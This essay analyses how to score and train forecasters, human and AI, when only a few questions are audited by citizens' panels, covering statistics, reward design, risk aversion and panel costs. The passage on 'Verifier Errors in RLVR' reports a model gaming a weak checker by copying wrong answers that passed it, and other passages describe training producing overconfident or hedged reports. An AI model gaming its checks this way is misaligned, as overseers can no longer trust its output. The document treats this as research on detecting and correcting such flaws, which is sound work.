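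Stratification, which means dividing the questions into groups and drawing a fixed number from each, also reduces noise. Suppose accurate forecasts are 0.99 or 0.01 on 800 settled questions and 0.7 on 200 disputed ones. An accurate forecaster's expected score is about 0.99 on a settled question and 0.79 on a disputed one, so her total is higher if the draw happens to include more settled questions. Drawing exactly 16 settled and 4 disputed questions removes this luck, keeps every question's audit chance at 2%, and cuts the variance of her total by about 31%.

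None of these methods reduces the uncertainty in the verdicts themselves, and neither does adding questions without adding audits. With 10,000 questions and 20 audits, the standard deviation of the total is still 5% of its mean, because the total depends on only 20 verdicts.

Correlated verdicts are even less informative. If one news story could sway every panel, and the scores on any two questions had a correlation of 0.1, the average score from 20 audits would have almost three times the variance of an average from 20 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of these audits would be no more informative about a forecaster's usual performance than ten independent ones.

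### Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one

An organiser might accept noisy pay but still want to know which forecaster to trust on the 980 questions without panels. A baseline doesn't help with this, because it adds the same amount to everyone's pay. The multiplier doesn't help either, because it multiplies every forecaster's score by the same factor.

Suppose the true chance of endorsement is 0.7 on every question. One forecaster reports 0.7 and another reports 0.6. When a panel endorses, the first scores 0.07 more than the second. When it rejects, she scores 0.13 less. On average she is ahead by

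0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the variance of this gap on one question as 4p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two forecasts. Here that is 0.84 × 0.01 = 0.0084, so the standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times the gap the organiser is trying to detect.

Averaging over n audits divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, and the result is called the standard error. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it is two standard errors wide. This requires

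n = 4 × 0.0084/0.01² = 336

audits, or about 17 rounds of 20. After a single round, the standard error is 0.02, twice the size of the gap. The worse forecaster has a 23% chance of finishing ahead and a 16% chance of a tie.

Larger errors take far fewer audits to detect. A rival who is off by 0.2 instead of 0.1 falls behind by 0.04 a question, and that gap reaches two standard errors after 84 audits. An error of 0.05 would take 1,344 audits.

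The organiser needs to compare forecasters on the same questions. If each forecaster had a separate set of audited questions, random variation in the verdicts would no longer partly cancel out, and each set would need 1,680 audits to detect the 0.01 gap.

The organiser can compare scores without knowing the true probabilities. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the questions' own uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected penalty of everyone who answers them, so it cancels when the organiser subtracts one score from another.

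A ranking can be a poor measure of forecasting skill. MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by an average of 0.002 points per match over 64 matches. The runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay suggests that a margin of about 0.02 would have been convincing, and concludes that he probably got lucky. He reckons that the tournament could place its top 15 to 20 forecasters only to within three to five positions.

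A larger field makes first place even less informative, since more entrants could win by luck. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with about 100 questions and found that the winner was less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best forecasters. An organiser with 20 audits would do better to drop clearly bad forecasters than to rely only on the top scorer.

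### Using the forecasts to stretch the verdicts

Some questions about the whole set need far fewer audits, such as what share of 1,000 policies the panels would endorse. An organiser could estimate this from the 20 audited policies alone, but that would ignore the forecasts for the other 980. Averaging all the forecasts would carry over any bias they share.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Zrnic and Candès based their method for unequal audit chances on it. In the simpler version in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the organiser corrects the average forecast by adding the average of verdict minus forecast on the audited questions.

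The gain depends on how much of the variation in verdicts the forecasts explain. Suppose the forecasts are accurate, and are 0.99 for 400 policies, 0.01 for another 400 and 0.7 for the remaining 200. With 20 verdicts alone, the estimated share has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Adding the forecasts cuts it to 5 points, about the same as with 100 verdicts alone. But if every policy has a forecast of 0.7, the forecasts explain none of the variation, so adding them does not change the standard error.

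Poor forecasts can make the estimate worse than one based on the verdicts alone, so statisticians often multiply the forecasts by a weight that the organiser can lower. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight keeps its variance no higher than if it used the verdicts alone.

However, the organiser has to estimate a suitable weight from its few verdicts and may get it wrong. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the exact error for small samples. They found that the tuned method beats using the reliable answers alone only if the correlation between the predictions and those answers exceeds a threshold, which depends on the number of reliable answers. The older guarantee that tuning never hurts holds only for large samples, so it doesn't cover 20 audits.

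An organiser can allow for this when planning audits. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of reliable answers a study needs. These reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions carry no information. For a new kind of question, using the number from the ordinary formulas is a sensible precaution.

If the forecasts come from a model trained on the audited verdicts, the organiser cannot fairly check the model against those same verdicts. It could set some aside for checking, but with only 20, it can hardly spare any. Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a method for this situation in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* and found that it gave more precise and more stable results than setting data aside.

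These methods do little for the 336-audit problem. They remove noise from differences between questions, which a prediction can capture. When two forecasters differ by the same 0.1 on every question and the true chance is always 0.7, all the noise comes from whether a particular panel happens to endorse or reject. Even a third forecaster who knew the chance was 0.7 could not predict which the panel would do.

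### What the noise does to learning

An organiser can also use audited scores to train an AI forecaster. In reinforcement learning, a model gives several answers to a question, each answer receives a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

A large constant in the reward adds noise to these adjustments, just as it does to pay, and trainers remove the constant in much the same way. According to *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), subtracting a baseline that depends only on the question reduces the noise without changing the average adjustment. Limited liability doesn't prevent this, because a negative reward doesn't require the model to pay anything.

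Trainers often use the average reward of the model's answers to the same question as the baseline. If one verdict scores all those answers, the constant disappears completely. Every answer to an unaudited question earns zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. When all questions have the same audit chance, training on scaled rewards is therefore the same as training on only the 20 audited questions with adjustments fifty times as large.

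Some trainers also divide the rewards by their standard deviation to keep the adjustments a steady size. With a proper score, this can undo the incentive to be honest. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the model tries two answers, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 answer scores 0.08 more than the 0.7 answer when the panel endorses and 0.32 less when it rejects. On average it scores lower, so the undivided rewards favour the honest answer. But with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between these gaps. Since 0.9 scores higher 70% of the time, training then pushes the model towards it.

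*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overconfidence in a model trained on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 7.9% were that extreme, though some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

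They also showed the model each question only once, because it started to memorise the outcomes when they repeated questions. This seriously limits an organiser with 20 verdicts, who would want to reuse them.

Reuse works better when answers are definitely right or wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on eight problems. A small Qwen model that had already been trained on a lot of mathematics improved by about 30 percentage points on a standard mathematics test. A Llama model without that training quickly got the eight problems right but improved by only 11 points on the test. In some tests, giving half or more of the problems wrong answers clearly hurt learning.

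Unlike a mathematics answer key, a forecaster's training data is noisy even when nobody has made a mistake. If the true chance of approval is 0.7, three verdicts in ten will be rejections. A model trained repeatedly on the same eight verdicts can get more reward by learning to predict 0 or 1 for each than by learning that the chance is 0.7.

Larger experiments suggest how many outcomes it takes to improve a forecaster. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about the news, each with a different proper score. On new questions, the average quadratic penalty fell from 0.186 before training to between 0.165 and 0.173. An organiser who audits 2% of questions would need about 354,000 questions to get that many verdicts.

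All five scores reward honesty equally in theory, but the copies trained with them ended up differently calibrated. Before training, the model's stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 11 percentage points on average. A logarithmic score cut this to 4 points and the quadratic score to 6, while a score that mostly penalises errors near 0.5 cut it only to 10. Most of the copies came from a single training run, so part of the difference may be luck. Still, scores that all provably reward honesty the most on average can lead a model to learn different things from a limited number of outcomes.

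The closest test of random audits in training is in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to a rule, but the automatic checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer that would pass the check, and ordinary training taught the model to copy it. By the end, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5% at the start.

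The researchers then audited accepted answers at random, divided each error they found by the audit probability, and used the result to steer the model away from such errors. Of the final answers, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Training used 320 answers, so auditing a quarter of those accepted took about 80 audits at most.

Sparse audits worked very well here, but the task was much easier than value forecasting. An audit showed for certain whether an answer was wrong, and the same trick explained most of the errors. The audit rate was also a quarter, far above 2%. Each training step used 16 answers, so at 2% nearly three-quarters of the steps would have had no audit. Moya and colleagues warn that small audit probabilities give a few answers very large weights, so a single correction may fail to reduce errors even though the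 corrections are right on average.

An organiser that trains its own forecaster can avoid the noise that comes from which reports the model happens to try, because once it has a verdict, it can calculate what every possible report would have scored. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) does this and adjusts the model directly towards a better score. This method suits a model that states a probability straight away, but a model that reasons in writing first still has to try out different lines of reasoning. In both cases, chance in the verdict still adds noise.

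Rewarding a model on a single outcome can also encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, and discusses grading the research behind a forecast instead. Such grades are available quickly and for every question, but they can favour reasoning that looks good over reasoning that predicts panels well.

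An organiser could try to reduce the noise by using a second model to predict the verdicts, rewarding every forecast according to that prediction, and adding a scaled correction on the audited questions, much as in prediction-powered inference. This keeps the reward right on average, but barely reduces the noise that matters for learning. Suppose the forecaster is choosing between reports of 0.7 and 0.6, the true chance is 0.7, and the second model also predicts 0.7. The variance of the difference in reward between the two reports falls only from 0.425 to 0.420. To reduce it much further, the organiser would have to shrink the correction, and the forecaster would then start to learn the second model's mistakes.

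## How risk-averse forecasters respond to larger, rarer payments

Rare audits make payments noisier, which doesn't matter to someone who cares only about her average payment. But most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, such as $50 in hand to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Economists describe a risk-averse person with a utility function u, which measures how much she values a given level of wealth. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and she chooses the option with the highest average utility.

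Let w be her wealth before any payment and m the stake, meaning the amount she receives per point of score after an audit. In the running example m is 1 without scaling and 50 with it. If she believes p and reports r, her expected utility is

q × [p × u(w + m × S(r, 1)) + (1 − p) × u(w + m × S(r, 0))] + (1 − q) × u(w).

The last term does not depend on her report, and q multiplies everything else. Her best report is therefore the same at any audit probability if the stake is fixed.

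The stake does matter. Under the quadratic score, raising the report slightly increases her payment after an endorsement at the rate 2m(1 − r) and reduces it after a rejection at the rate 2mr. At the best report, the two effects on her expected utility balance, which gives

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(wealth if endorsed)/u′(wealth if rejected)],

where u′ is the value to her of one more dollar. If she is risk-neutral, a dollar is worth the same in both cases, the last ratio is 1 and she reports p. If she is risk-averse and thinks endorsement is likely, an honest report leaves her richer after an endorsement, when she needs the money less. The ratio is then below 1 and she reports less than she believes. When she thinks rejection is likely, she reports more than she believes. Either way she moves towards 0.5, which pays 0.75 of the stake whatever the panel decides.

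A common choice for u is the logarithm of wealth, which makes the value of an extra dollar equal to one over wealth. The best reports are then as follows.

| Wealth | Stake | Best report for a belief of 0.7 | Best report for a belief of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.692 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.635 | 0.875 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.696 | 0.948 |

Reporting 0.635 is safer for her and lowers her expected score by only 0.004 points. The people reading her forecasts lose more, because she tells them that a policy has a 12.5% chance of rejection when she believes the chance is 5%. Asking more forecasters does not help if they are all risk-averse, because they all move their forecasts towards the middle.

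A baseline payment, which removes most of the noise from scaled payments, makes this distortion worse for a forecaster with little wealth. With a baseline of 0.79 and an honest report of 0.7, she would owe 13.21 after an audited rejection, more than the 10 she has. To avoid that debt, she reports about 0.553. The baseline moves money from audited cases to unaudited ones, which leaves her poorer in the only cases where her payment depends on her report and the verdict.

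The result that rarity makes no difference also depends on the forecaster treating a 2% chance as a 2% chance. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, give probability weighting as a second reason, besides attitudes to risk, why people may misreport. Many people overweight a small chance of a large prize. With scaled payments, an honest report of 0.7 gives the forecaster a 1.4% chance of 45.50 and a 0.6% chance of 25.50, and if she weights chances this way, she gives too much weight to the larger prize. Under one common weighting formula, ignoring risk aversion, her best report is 0.60 if every question has a panel and 0.87 if one in fifty does. Rare audits could therefore lead some people to exaggerate, while the larger stakes lead others to hedge.

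### Tenfold pay in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how larger stakes affect reported probabilities. In June 2009, they asked each of 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, about 30 possible results of rolling two ten-sided dice, with chances between 3% and 90%. For each result, participants picked a row from a table showing what they would earn if it happened and if it didn't. The rows followed the quadratic score, so each row corresponded to a reported probability, although the instructions never mentioned probabilities. At the end, the experimenter drew one of the 30 results, rolled the dice and paid participants only for their choice on that result.

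Every choice therefore had a 1 in 30 chance of counting. In the control group, the top payment was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group was offered payments ten times as large, so the top payment was slightly more than a new graduate's monthly salary. A third group saw the larger amounts but knew they were imaginary and received a flat fee.

If everyone had reported honestly, a one-point rise in the true chance would have raised the report by one point. Near the middle of the scale, it raised reports by about 0.74 points in the control group, 0.29 with tenfold pay and 0.90 with imaginary pay. On Armantier and Treich's fitted curves, the report for an event with a 70% chance is about 65% in the control group, 57% with tenfold pay and 68% with imaginary pay. Honest reports would have been below 7% for two of the ten simplest events. The control group gave an average of 1.07 confident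 reports (below 7% or above 93%), and the group with tenfold pay gave 0.02.

The experiment supports the prediction that people respond to the amount at stake if a choice counts, even when the choice probably won't count. But a 2% audit is a more extreme case, because every participant in the experiment knew she would be paid for one of her choices.

Logarithmic utility cannot explain a shift this large. Even with an unlimited stake, a forecaster with logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.7 would report 0.624. A forecaster with the same belief who reported 0.57 would have to be more than three times as risk-averse on economists' usual scale.

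Armantier and Treich also show that smaller payments do not always make people more honest. The effect depends on how fast a forecaster's aversion to a gamble grows when all its payments are multiplied by the same factor. If her aversion grows by more than that factor, larger payments pull her reports closer to one half, and if it grows by less, they bring her reports closer to her beliefs. The students fit the first pattern.

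Something besides risk aversion contributed to the distortion. The same chances led to more distortion when participants had to work them out from the sum of two dice, or from a coin toss that decided which of two events would count. With sums of dice, the control group's figure fell from 0.74 to 0.49. A person with a stable utility function would not react this way, and the researchers suggest that participants treated hard-to-calculate odds as if they were unknown. The odds of a panel's endorsement are unknown, so forecasters may hedge more on value questions than on simple dice.

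The flat fee produced the least biased reports, but also the noisiest, with the most mistakes in ranking the events. Armantier and Treich conclude that leaving out the reward for accuracy may be worth considering. That advice suits questions about dice, such as the chance that two dice add up to four, better than it suits panels, where the work can require a day of reading.

### When the forecaster has something else riding on the verdict

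Two more groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, whatever they had reported. This bonus should make a risk-averse person lower her report, because a lower report earns a higher score when the event doesn't happen and she gets no bonus. Participants did lower their reports, especially for likely events, but less than the theory predicts. With the larger bonus, reports fell below the true chance only for events with a chance above about 39%, whereas the theory predicts that they would do so for all events.

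Suppose a forecaster with wealth 10 and a stake of 50 would also gain 50 if the panel endorsed a policy. With logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.7, she reports about 0.52. She pushes the forecast down if she only expects to profit from the verdict. If she thought the forecast itself could help the policy, she would push it up, as an organiser who knows about her interest might expect.

The last two groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, at odds that doubled or quadrupled their money. In theory this can make reports useless, because a person who can bet on the event uses the bet to act on her beliefs and the report to insure the bet. At odds that double her money, she reports a probability of one half for a range of different beliefs. Real participants hedged like this to some extent. They bet more on likely events and reported lower probabilities for them than the control group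 did, but their reports still rose with the true probability. An organiser who runs a prediction market alongside scored forecasts gives forecasters the same opportunity to hedge.

### Correcting the reports afterwards

If a forecaster hedges in a regular way, the organiser can learn the pattern and undo it. *A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) presents a correction that works for several theories of how people deal with risk, including some that allow for probability weighting. Each person reports on events with known odds, and the researchers use the gap between her reports and the odds to work out her beliefs about other events.

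Offerman and colleagues asked people to judge 100 statements about where a share price would stand at the end of the year, after seeing a graph of its first six months, and then 20 statements about dice. Their printed instructions describe two ways of paying for the same work. In one group, the experimenters drew one of the 120 statements at random and paid a euro for every 500 points scored on it. In the other, they added up the points from all 120 statements and paid a euro for every 60,000. A perfect score earned €20 either way, and the average payment for a given quality of work was the same. Paying for one drawn statement is inverse-probability scaling with an audit chance of 1 in 120, while paying for the total is what forecasters would receive if every question had a panel. One judgement could earn €20 under the draw but at most 17 cents under the total, so a risk-averse person has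 much more reason to hedge under the draw.

An organiser could apply the same correction by mixing dice questions into the 1,000 value questions, with the same stake and chance of payment. Dice questions cost nothing to audit. If a forecaster reports 0.635 for dice events with a 70% chance, the organiser can treat her report of 0.635 on a policy as 0.7.

The Ouagadougou results suggest that the correction would depend on which dice questions the organiser asked, since harder odds led to more hedging. It also misses any private interest that a forecaster has in the panel's verdict but not in the dice. A forecaster who knows how the organiser will use her dice answers could distort them to shift her corrected forecasts.

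Offerman and Palley, in *Lossed in translation*, blame loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Their explanation also covers people who simply report one half. Suppose a forecaster thinks of the 0.75 that a report of 0.5 always earns as hers, and feels a shortfall from it twice as strongly as a gain. Her best report above one half is then

r = p/(p + 2 × (1 − p)),

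which is 0.54 for a belief of 0.7. For any belief between one third and two thirds, she does best to report exactly 0.5, and the organiser learns almost nothing. Reducing the stake would not help her, because it shrinks the gains and losses equally. Offerman and Palley adjusted the payments to allow for loss aversion, and found in an experiment that the new rule eliminated uninformative reports and brought out people's true beliefs. It needs no separate calibration for each person.

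### Paying in lottery tickets

The main alternative to correcting reports is lottery-ticket payment, in which the score sets the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the amount of money paid. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has a 91% chance of winning the prize if an audited panel endorses and a 51% chance if it rejects.

The organiser can run the lottery by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if her report, r, is above at least one of them when the panel endorses, or below at least one when it rejects. Her chances of winning are then 1 − (1 − r)² if the panel endorses and 1 − r² if it rejects, which are the two quadratic scores.

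Let M be the prize. A forecaster now ends up with either w + M or w, and nothing in between. Her expected utility is

u(w) + q × [expected score] × [u(w + M) − u(w)].

The last bracket is positive as long as she prefers more money to less. If there is no audit, she has w whatever she reported. Her report affects only the expected score, which is highest when she reports p. The proof holds for every increasing utility function and any audit probability above zero. People who misjudge small chances should also report honestly, provided they see the whole arrangement as one chance of one prize and prefer that chance to be higher.

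The proof does not show that a risk-averse forecaster will work as hard as before. The value of research to her is the improvement in her score times q × [u(w + M) − u(w)]. If the organiser cuts q from 1 to 0.02 and raises the prize M from 1 to 50, a risk-neutral forecaster has the same incentive to work. For a risk-averse forecaster, a prize of 50 is worth less than fifty times as much as a prize of 1. With logarithmic utility and wealth of 10, it is worth about 19 times as much, so she has only 38% of her original incentive. To restore it, the organiser would need a prize of about 1,164.

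Money payments do even worse here. The table shows, in thousandths of a unit, how much expected utility she gains from the day's reading that moves her belief from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3.

| Payment | Best report for a belief of 0.7 | Gain from a day's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Money, every question, stake 1 | 0.692 | 3.6 |
| Money, 2% audited, stake 50 | 0.635 | 0.57 |
| Tickets, every question, prize 1 | 0.700 | 3.8 |
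| Tickets, 2% audited, prize 50 | 0.700 | 1.4 |

Honest forecasts cost the organiser the same average of 0.79 per question in the second and fourth rows, but tickets give the forecaster about two and a half times as much incentive to read. With money, an audit pays her 37.50 even if she knows nothing and reports 0.5, so skill only adds to a payment that is already large. With tickets, a better score raises her chance of getting something instead of nothing.

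Tickets do not correct for an outside interest in the verdict. The forecaster who would gain 50 from an endorsement values the prize much more if the panel rejects the policy, since she then has only her original 10. If her belief is 0.7, her best report is 0.44, even lower than the 0.52 she would report if paid in money. Armantier and Treich note that tickets would still work in theory if everything she stood to gain from the event also came in tickets, but an organiser can't arrange that for a forecaster's shares or salary.

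### Explaining the tickets can make reports worse

Early experiments favoured paying forecasters in lottery tickets. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found evidence that participants paid this way behaved as if risk-neutral when forecasting under a quadratic score. Hossain and Okui (2013) found that the same kind of rule did better than paying the quadratic score in money. Paying in tickets soon became many experimenters' preferred way to ask about beliefs.

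In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked whether people are honest because of the incentives or in spite of them. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 3 in 10, and then asked them to report that chance. Students could win $8 and were told that an accurate answer gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw figures for how each possible answer would change its chances, while another group did not.

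Students who had the figures gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who didn't. When the true chance was not one half, the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the mistakes of students with the figures tended to lie towards one half. Only 15% of the students with the figures got the answer right every time, compared with 50% of those without them.

Forecasts closer to 50% can look attractive. Suppose the chance that the urn is red is 0.7 and a student considers saying 0.6. Her chance of the prize would fall from 91% to 84% if the urn is red and rise from 51% to 64% if it is blue. Losing 7 points to gain 13 looks worthwhile unless she remembers that red is more than twice as likely. Even if she does the calculation, she will find that saying 0.6 lowers her overall chance by only one percentage point, from 79% to 78%.

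A third group had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. These students' error rate for chances other than one half was 39.8%, lower than with the figures alone but still almost double the rate without any figures. The calculator mainly helped students who did well on a test of reflective thinking. A fourth group saw no figures when choosing but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. They started with the same error rate as the uninformed group, 21.7%, and ended at about 34%.

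Risk aversion doesn't explain these results well. In theory it should not matter when payment is in tickets, and students who avoided risk in a separate task were no more likely to misreport. That task may have been a rough measure, though, because it paid only one student per session. Some people also tend towards the middle for reasons unrelated to pay. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) describe such a bias in their own experiment, where people underestimated how varied a set of outcomes was. In Pittsburgh, however, this tendency disappeared when students didn't see the figures, so the incentives seem to have caused it for simple odds.

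These findings are compatible with Hossain and Okui's, because tickets can produce better reports than money even if the reports get worse when people see exactly how the tickets work. A bias of this size can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women about how they would rank in a competition. They found the gap again when they left out the figures, but not when they showed them.

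An organiser could treat forecasters like the uninformed group, telling them that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize and supplying the formula only on request. Only one of the 60 students in that group asked for it, but professional forecasters with a large prize at stake would be more curious, and hiding the rule would make it harder for them to trust the organiser. It may be better to publish the rule with a calculator that shows a forecaster, given her belief, her overall chance of winning for each report. Rare audits also slow the kind of learning that hurt the fourth group, since most forecasts produce no feedback.

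Language models seem to use such a calculator much better than the students did. Agents with the payoff tool that Zhou and colleagues built gave reports that differed from their original beliefs by an average of only 0.007 and 0.014 under the two rules that take back the benefit of being chosen. Unlike the students in the Pittsburgh study, the agents were competing for selection, and their scores weren't lottery tickets. But the result suggests that mistakes in combining two chances matter less when the forecaster is a language model with a tool that does the calculation.

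### Spreading, insuring or selling the risk

An organiser who prefers to pay money can reduce each forecaster's risk most simply by having everyone answer many questions. A forecaster who answers all 1,000 knows that exactly 20 will be audited. If her question on the voting age is one of them, she can expect about 750 from the other 19. The voting-age verdict changes her payment by about 20, which is small by comparison. With logarithmic utility and an initial wealth of 10, her best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.695, compared with 0.635 if this were her only question.

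This works only if the verdicts are mostly independent. If every panel would vote the same way, perhaps because the panels share a view of AI companies, her 20 audits amount to one gamble with a stake of 1,000, and she reports about 0.62. It also assumes that she thinks about her total pay. A forecaster who treats each question as a separate gamble will hedge on each one, however many she answers.

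Hanson suggested that traders could insure against his audit lottery, in which a market gambles its money for a chance to afford a judge. They would bet a separate pot of money on the other side of the lottery, and the pot would pay out if the market lost and their coupons became worthless.

The insurance takes a lot of cash. In Hanson's example, John has bet $5, and his coupon will pay $45 if the market wins its one-in-five gamble and he turns out to be right. He has to put $36 into the pot to also receive $45 when the market loses. The forecaster in the running example can expect 39.50 after an audit and nothing without one. She would have to put in 38.71, almost four times her wealth, to equalize the two outcomes.

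If somebody lends her the money, her payments are the same as under a baseline of 0.79, including the debt after an audited rejection. If she can choose how much insurance to buy at fair odds, she buys slightly less insurance than that and reports about 0.56. The insurance evens out her income between audited and unaudited questions, but it makes her forecast less honest because it leaves her poorer when a panel meets, and so more cautious about the verdict. Insuring the verdict as well would remove that worry, but also her reason to get the forecast right.

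Someone with more money can take over the whole gamble. A firm with wealth of 10,000 and logarithmic utility would report 0.6996 at a stake of 50, which is close enough to honest for practical purposes. It could pay its forecasters a salary and keep the audit payments, much as the firms in Abramowicz's proposal would buy claims from people who could not afford to wait for a tribunal.

The firm then has to get good work from its employees, and it sees no more verdicts than the organiser does. Large bonuses for audited successes would put the risk back on the employees, while a flat salary would leave the firm to judge their work by reading it. An organiser who paid for convincing reasoning would have the same difficulty, but the firm loses its own money when it is persuaded by a bad argument, and it can test its methods on other questions that do resolve. Sponsors therefore look more promising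 than insurance, at least where there are enough of them to compete.

### Are AI forecasters risk-averse?

When a company owns the AI system that makes the forecasts, the company receives the payments. A payment of 50 means little to a large company, so the company has good reason to want the highest average score. Whether the system aims for that depends on how the company trained it and instructs it.

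The experiments by Zhou and colleagues cannot show whether language models are risk-averse, because the payoff tool had already averaged the payments across verdicts. A model given the separate payment for each verdict might respond differently, especially if it has learned from human writing to treat a safe option as the sensible one.

An organiser can use dice to test whether a model hedges when stakes rise. The organiser asks the model about events with known odds, using the same payment rule at a stake of 1 and a stake of 50, and compares the reports. If the reports for a 70% chance fall from 0.69 to 0.63, the model is hedging. The test doesn't need a panel, so the organiser can repeat it thousands of times and can also check whether telling the model to maximise average earnings removes the hedging.

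Reinforcement learning normally trains a model to increase its average reward, which favours risk-neutral behaviour. But trainers sometimes cap or compress large rewards so that no single example can destabilise training. Rare audits with scaled payments produce such large rewards, and capping them has the same effect as a utility function that flattens out.

If a trainer multiplies the quadratic score by 50 and then caps the reward at 40, a report of 0.553 earns exactly 40 when the panel endorses. A higher report earns no more if the panel endorses and earns less if it rejects, so 0.553 is the best report whether the model's belief is 0.7, 0.95 or 0.99. With a cap of 10, any report between about 0.11 and 0.89 earns 10 whatever the verdict, so an audit provides no training signal for choosing among them.

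Some trainers take the logarithm of one plus the reward. This is equivalent to giving the model logarithmic utility and a wealth of 1, and the model's best report for a belief of 0.7 is then 0.625. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number does not change the best report, but dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation does.

When every question has the same audit probability, the trainer can easily avoid the capping problem by leaving out the multiplier and training on the plain scores of the audited forecasts, which already lie between 0 and 1. If audit probabilities differ, the trainer can apply any cap to the plain score first, then weight the example by the multiplier.

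Lottery tickets offer another protection. The trainer gives the model a reward of either 1 or 0, and the model's score is its chance of getting the 1. Capping or compressing these rewards changes the gap between them but cannot change which report is most likely to earn the higher one. However, the lottery also makes the rewards noisier. With a belief of 0.7 and an honest report, the variance of the reward on an audited question rises about fivefold, from 0.034 to 0.166, which is a serious problem for a model that learns from only 20 verdicts.

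## What deliberation costs and how many audits are worth buying

More verdicts would make forecasters' pay depend less on chance and give a model more to learn from. The number an organiser should buy depends on how much a panel costs and how often a second panel would agree with the first.

### What a panel costs

*Citizens' assemblies*, a guide by the British think tank Institute for Government, gives average costs from an OECD database of deliberative processes. The 89 citizens' assemblies in the database had 85 members, met for nine days and cost £758,094 on average. The 231 citizens' juries were smaller, with averages of 46 people, five days and £83,932. Some organisers did not report their costs, so both average costs come from a smaller sample.

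The table applies these prices to 20 audits, to the 336 audits needed to tell an accurate forecaster from one who is off by 0.1, and to a panel on every question.

| Process | 20 audits | 336 audits | 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' jury | £1.7 million | £28 million | £84 million |
| Average citizens' assembly | £15 million | £255 million | £758 million |

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, says over 1,000 have been held worldwide. Auditing every question would take about 1,000 more.

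National assemblies can cost much more than the average. Ireland's assembly on drug use met six times and cost €1.6 million, according to the Kildare Nationalist's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. Scotland's Climate Assembly cost £1.97 million. The secretariat took 45% of that, contracts for work such as recruitment and facilitation took 31%, and gifts, travel and subsistence for the members and conveners took only 9%, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens’ Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers*. Jurors' pay was also a small item in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021). Each of the 18 jurors received £525 for five days, a total of £9,450, which is about a ninth of what an average jury costs.

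Most of the potential savings are therefore in staff and venues. An earlier Scottish assembly, on the country's future, held only four of its six planned meetings in person because of the pandemic. It cost £938,000, which was £432,000 under budget, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*. AI may cut staff costs further. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to allow structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens.

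But every extra participant still has to give up their time. Involve, a British charity that runs assemblies, suggests a gift of about £75 a day in its *Frequently asked questions*. At that rate, four days for 10,000 people would cost £3 million, as much as 35 average juries. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note in *Habermolt* that AI-mediated deliberation still takes a lot of each user's time, and they have built a platform where AI agents deliberate on users' behalf. This saves users time, but the verdict no longer comes from people who have deliberated.

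Deliberative polls are larger than most assemblies but spread their cost over many questions. The four American polls behind *DeliberationBench* had 393 to 962 participants. At Involve's rate, gifts for 523 people over a three-day weekend would cost about £118,000, before travel, hotels and staff. If the poll covered 40 proposals, that would be about £3,000 per proposal. Assemblies can also spread their costs. The one on Scotland's future made 60 recommendations, at about £16,000 each.

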